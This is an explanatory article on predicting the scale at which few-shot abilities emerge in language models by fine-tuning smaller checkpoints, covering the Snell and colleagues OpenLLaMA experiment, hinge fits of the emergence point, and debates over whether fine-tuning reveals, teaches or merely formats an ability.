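# Fine-tuning small models to forecast when few-shot abilities emerge at larger scale

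## Why small models do not show when an ability will appear

A language model is a program that predicts text, and bigger models trained on more text predict it better. This overall improvement follows a regular curve, so developers can estimate it for models they have not yet built. Particular skills are harder to predict. On some tasks, every small model does no better than random guessing, and models begin to succeed only past a certain scale. Emergence prediction means estimating that scale before models reach it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) posed the problem this way and proposed training today's weak models a little on the task itself. This lowers the scale at which they begin to succeed, and the method uses that lower threshold to estimate where models without the extra training will succeed. The intended users include developers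 choosing training data and policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities.

### Training, prompting and fine-tuning

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. A training procedure runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task, and a lower loss means a more capable model. It equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text, and is measured in nats. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token (e to the power −2.2), and a loss of 1.8 nats to about 17%.

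Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes, counted in FLOPs. A common rule, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens therefore costs about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs. The regular curve mentioned above is a scaling law, and its usual form is

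loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d the number of tokens, and the Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to data. The term ε is the error that no amount of scale removes. Researchers need not train a new model for every point on such a curve, because developers often save copies of a model partway through pretraining. These copies are checkpoints, and a single training run can supply a whole series of them, from weak to strong.

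Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to use a pretrained model for a task. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and learns a small correction to each large matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. The rank is the width of these thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with nearly 17 million for full fine-tuning.

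### Emergence, and five tests of it

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay at the level of guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model, at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, began to get them right. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOPs for the same test.

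The threshold is not a fixed property of the task, as that difference suggests. Wei and colleagues note that better training data could lower it. Part of the variation comes from measuring scale in parameters or FLOPs. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and found that models with the same pretraining loss scored similarly on 12 tests, regardless of size. They therefore redefined emergence in terms of pretraining loss, and Snell and colleagues use the same definition.

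Five tests recur in what follows, and each has its own floor.

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced, has 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems with no options to choose from; always giving the commonest answer in the training set scores 2.6%.
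- CommonsenseQA, from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, has 12,247 everyday-knowledge questions with five options, which puts chance at 20%.
- CoLA, from Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, has 10,657 sentences to classify as acceptable English or not. About 70% are acceptable, so plain accuracy would reward a model for always saying yes; the usual score is instead a correlation from −1 to 1, on which answers unrelated to the truth average 0.
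- APPS, the subject of *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), has 10,000 programming problems. A solution counts only if the program passes every test case, about 21 per problem in the test set, and the floor is practically zero.

### The forecasting problem

Suppose every model now available scores at chance on a task under few-shot prompting. Snell and colleagues call these pre-emergence models. The problem is to predict from these models alone the scale at which a later model will first score above chance. A forecaster can extrapolate from the scores only after they have started to climb.

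Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU. The three smaller models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. A straight line fitted to only these three scores, against the logarithm of the parameter count, is almost level and gives 25.6% for a model with 175 billion parameters. The model of that size actually scored 43.9%.

A forecaster who suspects a threshold will do no better. They could fit a line that stays flat at 25.6%, the average of the three scores, up to some bend and then rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the three scores don't show where the bend should go.

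| Assumed bend (parameters) | Squared error on the three small models | Forecast at 175 billion | Forecast at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.74 | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| 100 billion | 0.74 | 30.5% | 45.6% |
| 1 trillion | 0.74 | 25.6% | 25.6% |

The three versions fit the scores equally well because each one bends beyond the last data point. The first turns out to be nearly right, but the scores give no reason to prefer it. The slope of 20 points was also made up, and the scores don't constrain it either. Testing more small models would measure the floor more precisely but would not locate the bend. Chance-level scores show little more than that the models have not yet reached the threshold.

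Scores slightly above zero are hardly more useful. On APPS, Snell and colleagues report 0.04% for each of the two smaller versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 and 0.16% for the largest. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the smaller models solved two each and the largest solved eight. That difference could reflect a steep improvement with scale, or it could be luck.

A long flat stretch in performance can also mislead people about why a model fails. GPT-3 did not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given a single example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so scale alone was enough.

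### Is the threshold in the model or in the marking?

All of this assumes that the flat stretch is real. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that it is usually a product of the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, roughly independently, then scores about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the score from 0.03% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The graph shows a late jump even though per-token accuracy improved steadily. On a 1,000-question test, the model with p = 0.2 would probably score exactly zero.

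"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored, and its evidence is good for arithmetic. Rescoring GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong tokens turned the jump into a smooth slope. With more test questions, even the smallest models were above chance on the original all-or-nothing score. The paper also examines the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and finds that more than 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match with the target answer, and credit only when the correct option gets the highest probability. If the argument held everywhere, forecasting would be much easier, because one could choose a smooth metric, extend its curve, and convert the result back into the score one cares about.

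Snell and colleagues have two replies. First, in many settings the all-or-nothing score is what matters. For example, a program that is nearly right may be useless. Second, they still see a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they score models by the log-probability of the answer, which is a continuous measure. Du and colleagues had found the same on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The probability their models assigned to the correct option stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

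A third measure in that study, the Brier score, started improving earlier. It is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, even though neither is more accurate than chance. Du and colleagues therefore do not count every fall in the Brier score as progress on the task.

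The empirical reply seems sound for multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter, so errors don't build up over a string of tokens. It does not cover GSM8K, where a model must reason through several steps to reach a correct final number. That is the situation p^L describes, and neither group tried a continuous metric on GSM8K. The GSM8K threshold may therefore be due more to how answers are scored than the MMLU threshold is.

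Even where a smooth metric exists, it may not show at what scale the score will change. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were flat, but this improvement did not reveal at what scale the scores would rise. One reason, for multiple-choice tests, is that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while one wrong option's rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The model now answers incorrectly, even though it has improved on the smooth metric.

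In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on counting and addition from hundreds of random starting points, with everything else the same. As models grew, performance rose smoothly for some starting points and jumped suddenly for others. Around the threshold, runs of the same size fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even under a continuous metric. The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually with scale. The evidence for large models comes from partly re-initialised models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If large models do behave this way, the threshold in any one model family depends partly on chance, which limits how precisely it can be forecast.

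### How reliable forecasts are now

Forecasts of loss are more reliable than forecasts of task scores. Lourie and colleagues (2026) find that scaling laws for loss hold in models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This requires thorough tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could find no usable law. With 256, they fitted a law on models of up to 34 million parameters that was accurate when tested at 268 million. Extrapolating much further is risky. When they repeated the fit on fresh samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at large scales, because each fit gave a different value for ε.

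The same paper repeats a finding that scores scale reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. The figure comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

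The figure describes only one set of experiments, and the pattern for a given task can change with the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in that study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options. Of the 28 failures, only the sudden breakthroughs are cases of emergence. A method for locating thresholds does not help with tasks where larger models do worse.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem by relying on the finding that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. A researcher can then pick the better of two designs by loss alone, without knowing what either will eventually be able to do. However, this finding does not predict the loss at which a given ability will appear. To check the link between loss and task scores in their own models, the team had to use tasks on which small models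 already do better than chance, such as easy science questions. When small models still perform at chance on a task, a forecaster has to change something so that they do better. One option is to give hints with the question. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which moves the threshold for the ability towards weaker models.

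## The point of emergence and how fine-tuning moves it

To measure how far fine-tuning moves a threshold, one first needs a number for where the threshold is. Snell and colleagues get this number by fitting a hinge to the scores, which is a line that runs flat and then, from some corner onwards, rises at a constant slope. Machine-learning papers call this shape a ReLU. The formula is

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

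Perf is a model's score on the task, and L is its pretraining loss. B is the floor, the score of models that cannot do the task. E is the point of emergence, the loss at the elbow of the line. The term max(E − L, 0) is zero for any model whose loss is above E, so that model scores B. Below E, the score rises by A points for every nat the loss falls. For example, if B = 25, E = 1.8 and A = 100 on a four-option test, models with losses of 2.2 and 1.9 both score 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%.

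Stronger models have lower loss, so graphs of emergence usually put high losses on the left. When the threshold moves towards weaker models, E increases. If fine-tuning raised E from 1.8 to 2.0 in the example and changed nothing else, the model at 1.9 would go from 25% to 35%, while the model at 2.2 would still score at chance. L always means the checkpoint's loss before any fine-tuning, because it measures how good the pretrained model was.

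Earlier researchers had fitted smooth exponential curves to task scores, and Snell and colleagues accept that such curves describe the scores well. But these curves have no corner and never quite reach chance, so the forecaster has to decide how many points above chance count as success. For example, if a model with loss L scores 20 · e^(−5(L − 1.5)) points above chance, a cut-off of one point puts the threshold at a loss of 2.10, and a cut-off of two points puts it at 1.96. The hinge removes that choice because its corner marks the threshold. It fits the rising scores less well, but the team wanted to locate the threshold, not to forecast how scores grow beyond it.

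The simplification affects E slightly. If real scores climb gently at first and steeply later, adding stronger models to the fit makes the line steeper and moves its corner to a lower loss. The corner can also come before any improvement is noticeable in the scores. On GSM8K the fitted E is 1.98, so three of the smallest model's checkpoints count as past emergence even though they score below 3%.

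Du and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the score above chance is zero until the loss falls below a threshold and can then rise along any curve. The hinge is the case where that curve is a straight line. They also show how to turn a threshold in loss into a threshold in size. If the amount of training text is fixed, a model with N parameters has a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting this equal to E and solving for N gives

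N = N₀ · (E − L∞)^(−1/α)

If E is at or below L∞, no model trained on that amount of text reaches the threshold, whatever its size. Small errors in E also cause large errors in the calculated model size. With L∞ = 1.4 and α = 0.3, for instance, lowering E from 1.8 to 1.7 raises the required number of parameters by a factor of 2.6.

### The OpenLLaMA experiment

In 2023, Geng and Liu released OpenLLaMA V1, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained all of them on the RedPajama text dataset and published intermediate checkpoints. With few-shot prompting, the 3B checkpoints score at or near the floor on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, whereas the 7B and 13B models rise above it before training ends. Snell and colleagues could therefore find the few-shot point of emergence directly by fitting a hinge to the few-shot scores of all three sizes.

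They then fine-tuned the checkpoints of every size on each task's full training data. They also fine-tuned the 3B checkpoints on random subsets of that data, down to the smallest that still showed an elbow, often a few hundred examples.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | 3B checkpoints (pretraining tokens seen) | Smallest share of the data | Few-shot E (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 6 (42 billion to 1 trillion) | 1/16 | 1.81 |
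| GSM8K | 6, with reasoning | 8 (21 billion to 1 trillion) | 1/32 | 1.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 9 (10 billion to 1 trillion) | 1/32 | 1.83 |
| CoLA | 5 | 9 (10 billion to 1 trillion) | 1/128 | 1.83 |

The number of checkpoints differs between tasks because fitting a hinge requires models on both sides of its corner. The team started with the same six checkpoints for every task, but on three tasks the earliest was already well above the floor after full-data fine-tuning, so they added earlier ones. They drew two random samples at each subset size because one small sample may happen to be more useful than another. With one full-data run and two runs per fraction for each checkpoint, the total is 78 fine-tuned 3B models for MMLU, 189 for CoLA and 524 altogether.

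Each fine-tuning run updated all the model's weights. The team held back a tenth of the training data and normally stopped a run when the loss on that tenth stopped improving, which limits how much a model can memorise a small subset. The GSM8K training examples included worked solutions, which trained the models to write out their reasoning before the final number.

MMLU has no proper training set, so the team trained on its test questions and evaluated the models on its validation questions. The evaluation questions were new to the models, but they covered the same subjects in the same format as the training questions. The MMLU shift therefore came from training data that very closely matched the evaluation, and less similar data might well produce a smaller shift.

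Fine-tuning moved the elbow towards weaker models on all four tasks. Fine-tuned scores stay flat and then rise, as prompted scores do, but the rise begins at a higher loss. Some checkpoints that do no better than guessing when prompted therefore do clearly better once fine-tuned. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints do no better than guessing even after fine-tuning on the full data, so the elbow can be located. On CoLA, full-data fine-tuning lifted every checkpoint above guessing, even the 3B model trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the experiment can only show that the elbow lies at a higher loss than that model's. Fine-tuning on smaller subsets of the data moves the CoLA elbow back into the range of the checkpoints.

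On both MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning on each larger subset of the data moved the elbow further towards weaker models. With less data, the elbow stays closer to its few-shot position, and the forecasting method extrapolates this trend to almost no data.

Model size made little difference once loss was equal. Du and colleagues had already found this for prompted models, and Snell and colleagues found it for fine-tuned ones. A larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so Snell and colleagues compared late checkpoints of the 3B model with early checkpoints of the 13B model. Because these match, checkpoints from one low-compute training run can stand in for a series of models of different sizes. All the team's emergence forecasts for OpenLLaMA depend on this substitution.

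Fine-tuning also raised the flat part of the curve. Snell and colleagues attribute most of this to trivial regularities in the training data, such as how often each answer occurs. On GSM8K, learning the most common answer is enough to reach the 2.6% floor. Doing the same doesn't help on MMLU, where Du and colleagues found the correct answers spread evenly over the four options, or on CoLA, where the correlation score gives no credit for always answering yes. A forecaster who mistook the small gain on GSM8K for the first sign of ability would place the elbow much too early. Snell and colleagues account for this gain by adding a constant, Δ, which raises the floor for fine-tuned models only.

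### What else moves the elbow

Fine-tuning shows the model examples of the task, adds new trainable parameters or adjusts existing ones, and changes how the model processes every input. Snell and colleagues tried to separate these effects on MMLU, using checkpoints of all three model sizes.

Low-rank adaptation moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did at ranks 64, 4, 2 and even 1. To make the comparison fair, the team scaled the low-rank corrections so that, at the same learning rate, the weights changed by about as much as in full fine-tuning. The shift evidently does not require adjusting billions of weights independently.

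Prefix tuning barely moved the elbow. This method freezes the model's weights and trains a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the question. It raised the scores of models that were already past the threshold, so the training had some effect. Changing the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt from zero to five didn't meaningfully move the elbow either.

The pattern suggests that the weights have to change, although the evidence against prompts is weaker than the evidence for low-rank adaptation. The team used a prefix of only eight vectors. Giving it more capacity made training unstable and generally worsened the results, so a better version of the method might have moved the elbow. They also did not test prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which they acknowledge could do more.

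The comparison of zero and five examples also matters for the forecast, because Snell and colleagues later represent a five-example prompt by setting the number of fine-tuning examples in their formula to five. That choice is a convention, and this experiment does not show that prompting with five examples is equivalent to fine-tuning on five.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Using weak checkpoints to forecast strong models makes sense only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. This assumption can fail because pretraining loss is an average over all the training text, and as Du and colleagues point out, the loss differs from one document to another. Suppose half the text is code and half is prose. A model with a loss of 1.5 on the code and 2.5 on the prose averages 2.0, and so does a model with a loss of 2.0 on both, but the first is probably the better programmer.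 Models tend to divide their errors in a similar way if they learn from the same mixture of text, but may not if the mixtures differ.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what breaks the link, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one aspect of pretraining at a time and compared the models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to test questions. To vary the architecture, they trained both Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The table shows four of their models, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader collection of web text.

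| Model | Pretraining text | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama, 417 million parameters | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same design and the same average loss on general text, yet their losses on MMLU answers differ by more than 3 nats. Swapping Llama for Mamba while keeping the same pretraining text makes far less difference. Model size, learning rate and the length of text a model reads at once hardly mattered across the study, but even removing duplicate documents from a collection slightly shifted the relationship between loss and ability. Lourie and colleagues call this relationship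 the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss), and it depends on the models sharing their pretraining data.

OpenLLaMA V1 meets this condition. But a developer who changes the training text between model generations cannot assume that the old threshold still applies. Snell and colleagues raise a separate concern about models with a very different architecture, which the Mamba results partly address.

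They do not settle it, because the loss on correct answers is a different measure from the score. One series of Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the usual curve. Two models could match on such a curve and still begin to succeed at different points. Du and colleagues also noticed one exception in published results for the original LLaMA models, where the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this but could not confirm it without the checkpoints.

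Values of E are comparable only when loss is measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The MMLU threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues found applies to their own mixture of English and Chinese. The figure for OpenLLaMA is 1.81, but this doesn't show that OpenLLaMA needs to be a better model before it can do the task. When Snell and colleagues measured the loss of the same OpenLLaMA models on C4 instead, the MMLU elbow was at 2.23. The gap between tasks' thresholds can also differ. MMLU and GSM8K had roughly the same threshold in the models of Du and colleagues, but their thresholds are 0.17 nats apart in OpenLLaMA.

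### The premise after fine-tuning

The method also requires models with equal loss to respond equally to fine-tuning, which the evidence from prompting does not show. Several studies have found models with equal loss that respond differently. In most of these studies, the models were pretrained differently.

The clearest case comes from Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model several times on the same data with different values of weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. The loss was 2.6088 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.7064 with a decay of 1.0, but the model with the higher loss was noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The difference in loss is almost 0.1 nats, the largest error that Snell and colleagues allow in a successful forecast.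 Across all the models in the study, lower loss did tend to go with better fine-tuned results, but each comparison involved at most ten models.

The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights, has a similar effect. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared a newer optimizer, Muon, with the standard AdamW on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon consistently reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining text the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, because they learned the new task while forgetting less of the old material. On a set of mathematics questions, this reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at only 10 in the largest. The result somewhat overstates the problem for emergence prediction, since a forecaster who only wants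 the score on the new task doesn't care about forgetting. The change with model size is still a concern for a method that extrapolates from small models to large ones.

When several parts of the training change together, loss can be worse than chance at predicting which model will do better after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in training objective, text mixture and filtering. They fine-tuned all 50 and compared all 1,225 pairs. The model with the lower perplexity did better in 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 35% on factual questions answered from memory and 38% on questions answered with the help of retrieved documents.

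This is a reason not to compare models from different recipes by their loss, but it does not directly test the premise, which holds the data and the objective fixed. The best single indicator Zeng and colleagues found was the few-shot score on retrieval questions, which correctly predicted the better model in 70 to 77% of pairs. Before emergence, a forecaster cannot use few-shot scores on the task itself in this way.

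Keeping the recipe constant, as OpenLLaMA does, avoids these problems but leaves others that arise within a single training run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on standard question-answering tests. They argue that longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so a change of the same size does more damage. If this happened to the later checkpoints in an emergence experiment, their scores would fall below the trend set by the weaker checkpoints, and the fitted elbow would be wrong.

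OpenLLaMA probably avoided this damage. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed none at 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter, and the 3B OpenLLaMA model was trained on only about 330 per parameter. This ratio may not be exactly the right measure, but on this evidence the OpenLLaMA checkpoints are well below the level where damage appeared. Many newer small models are much closer to that level. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

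The learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters. In controlled tests on models with 30 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining did more widespread damage when they used the same learning rate for every checkpoint. When they tuned the rate for each checkpoint, very long pretraining still harmed performance on two classification tasks. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, it harmed only performance on general text. Snell and colleagues tried several learning rates but report a single one for each task, so anyone repeating their experiment on a heavily trained model should probably tune the rate for each checkpoint.

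Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, which reduces the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run has had only part of that reduction. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate improves the loss without reliably improving the model after fine-tuning. A mid-run checkpoint may therefore fine-tune better than its loss suggests. If the effect were large in OpenLLaMA, an early 13B checkpoint should outperform a late 3B checkpoint with the same loss after fine-tuning, but Snell and colleagues saw no such gap.

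Chance is harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues found that it matters in small models, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds that the random starting weights also affect when during training an ability appears. The ability appears abruptly, when the model learns at least one attention pattern that the task requires, meaning a tendency to give weight to particular earlier tokens. Larger models tend to do this earlier.

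Fine-tuning does not necessarily even out such differences. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on made-up statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples drawn either entirely from the Americas or entirely from the rest of the world. On new questions of the same kind, the median model answered 89% correctly. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and pretraining loss accounted for only 17% of the variation.

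The benchmarks in the OpenLLaMA experiment resemble the easier case, because the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions. The agreement between the 3B, 7B and 13B models is also some evidence that the results were not mainly due to luck. But each model comes from a single training run, and three runs are too few to show how much the point of emergence would vary if the developers trained the same models again.

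## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability, teach it, or teach the test format?

Fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, but the OpenLLaMA experiment does not show why. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model that further pretraining would have brought about anyway, or only brings out an ability the model already has. Research on benchmarks suggests a third explanation, that the model mostly learns how to take the test.

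A checkpoint may score at chance when prompted but well above chance after fine-tuning. On the surfacing interpretation, the checkpoint could already do the task, but the prompt failed to trigger the ability. If so, a little fine-tuning should be enough to bring the ability out, and other interventions, such as editing the checkpoint's internal activations, should also work. The distance between the fine-tuned and few-shot elbows would then be a delay between having the ability and showing it when prompted, and a forecast could succeed only if that delay is regular.

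If fine-tuning teaches the ability, the checkpoint could not do the task beforehand, and the examples supplied something it would otherwise have had to learn from more pretraining text. More examples should keep helping, and no method should elicit the ability from the checkpoint before fine-tuning. The forecast then depends on how much pretraining a given number of task examples replaces. It holds as long as the pretraining text keeps supplying the same things at the same rate.

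Fine-tuning may only teach the model the test format. A model may be able to name the capital of Australia but unable to pick the right letter from a list of four cities. If format is what the model lacks, the gain from fine-tuning should carry over to other tests in the same format and shrink when the same questions appear in a different one. The gain should also be smaller for models whose pretraining data included many such questions. This case is the hardest for a forecaster, because the few-shot threshold would depend on how much test-like text the developer includes in the pretraining data.

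These readings can all be partly true, and the balance may differ between tests.

### Why scores cannot settle it

Scores would rise after fine-tuning under all three explanations, so a rise doesn't show which one is correct. Knowing the training method doesn't help much either. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes, fine-tuning examples may come from people, a search procedure or a stronger model, so the same training method can bring out an existing skill or teach a new one.

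Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much usable information a model takes from its examples. Their quantity is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions. Suppose the training set has 1,000 four-option questions. A model that guesses has a loss of 2 bits per question, and training brings this down to 0.5 bits. If the loss drops after only 20 examples, the sum is 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. If it falls in a straight line over all 1,000, the sum is about 750 bits. The scores before and after are the same in both cases, but a model that needed 30 bits probably had the ability already, and one that needed 750 had to learn it.

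Formats are simple, so a model learns them quickly. This complicates the measurement because it shows up as a burst of information from the earliest examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. Their predictions come from deliberately simple mathematical models. Snell and colleagues report scores rather than this quantity, but anyone repeating their experiment could compute it from the training logs.

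The elbow on MMLU and GSM8K kept moving as the training set grew, which suggests that at least some of the shift came from learning. If fine-tuning had only reminded the model of what it could already do, or only taught it to reply with a letter, the smallest subsets should have provided most of the benefit.

### Abilities that a prompt does not reach

Image generators provide the clearest demonstration of a hidden ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training set. With an ordinary prompt, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. But from about 6,000 steps, and not before, every run could produce small blue circles if the team either edited the model's internal activations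 or exaggerated the colour in the prompt.

The same thing happened with photographs of faces. Editing the activations began to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts for a woman wearing a hat were still failing after 2 million.

These models therefore had two thresholds: they acquired the ability abruptly, and a plain prompt elicited it only later, if at all. If language models behave the same way, fine-tuning on plenty of data should give a threshold close to the earlier one, while few-shot prompting gives the later one. This would explain the emergence shift, but a forecaster could then identify exactly when a model acquires the hidden ability and still be wrong about when a prompt will elicit it. The five runs acquired the ability at about the same time but began responding to prompts at different times, and Park and colleagues suggest that the delay can be arbitrarily long.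 How far this applies to language models is uncertain, since most of the evidence comes from toy images with two or three attributes.

The best evidence that fine-tuning reveals abilities language models already have is how few parameters sometimes need to be trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, less than the 2,000 needed to record the answers to 1,000 four-option questions, so the knowledge must have been in the model already. This fits the earlier finding that rank-1 corrections move the MMLU elbow about as far as full fine-tuning does.

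Training can also work with almost no correct answers. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave each model a single labelled question to show it the form of the task. The model then answered the test questions repeatedly and was rewarded whenever its answer matched its own most common one. In published results on mathematics tests, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher than the base model on average. The gap almost disappeared when every model went through this procedure. One correct answer cannot teach much mathematics, so most of the published gain was probably not new reasoning ability.

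The exception was models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, which kept a consistent lead. Fine-tuning evidently can teach an ability, given the right examples. The procedure is also least informative about pre-emergence models, which matter most here. Wang and Heckel warn that rewarding the most common answer can fail if a model lacks some minimal competence, as these models may well do.

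### When only a small piece is missing

A small amount of training doesn't prove that the ability was already complete, because the model may have lacked one small part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests this directly on models with up to 410 million parameters. The researchers found the first checkpoint that could do a simple task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and copied some of its attention patterns into the checkpoint saved just before it. Copying patterns from 16 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses, recovered most of the ability. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of the other parts the task required.

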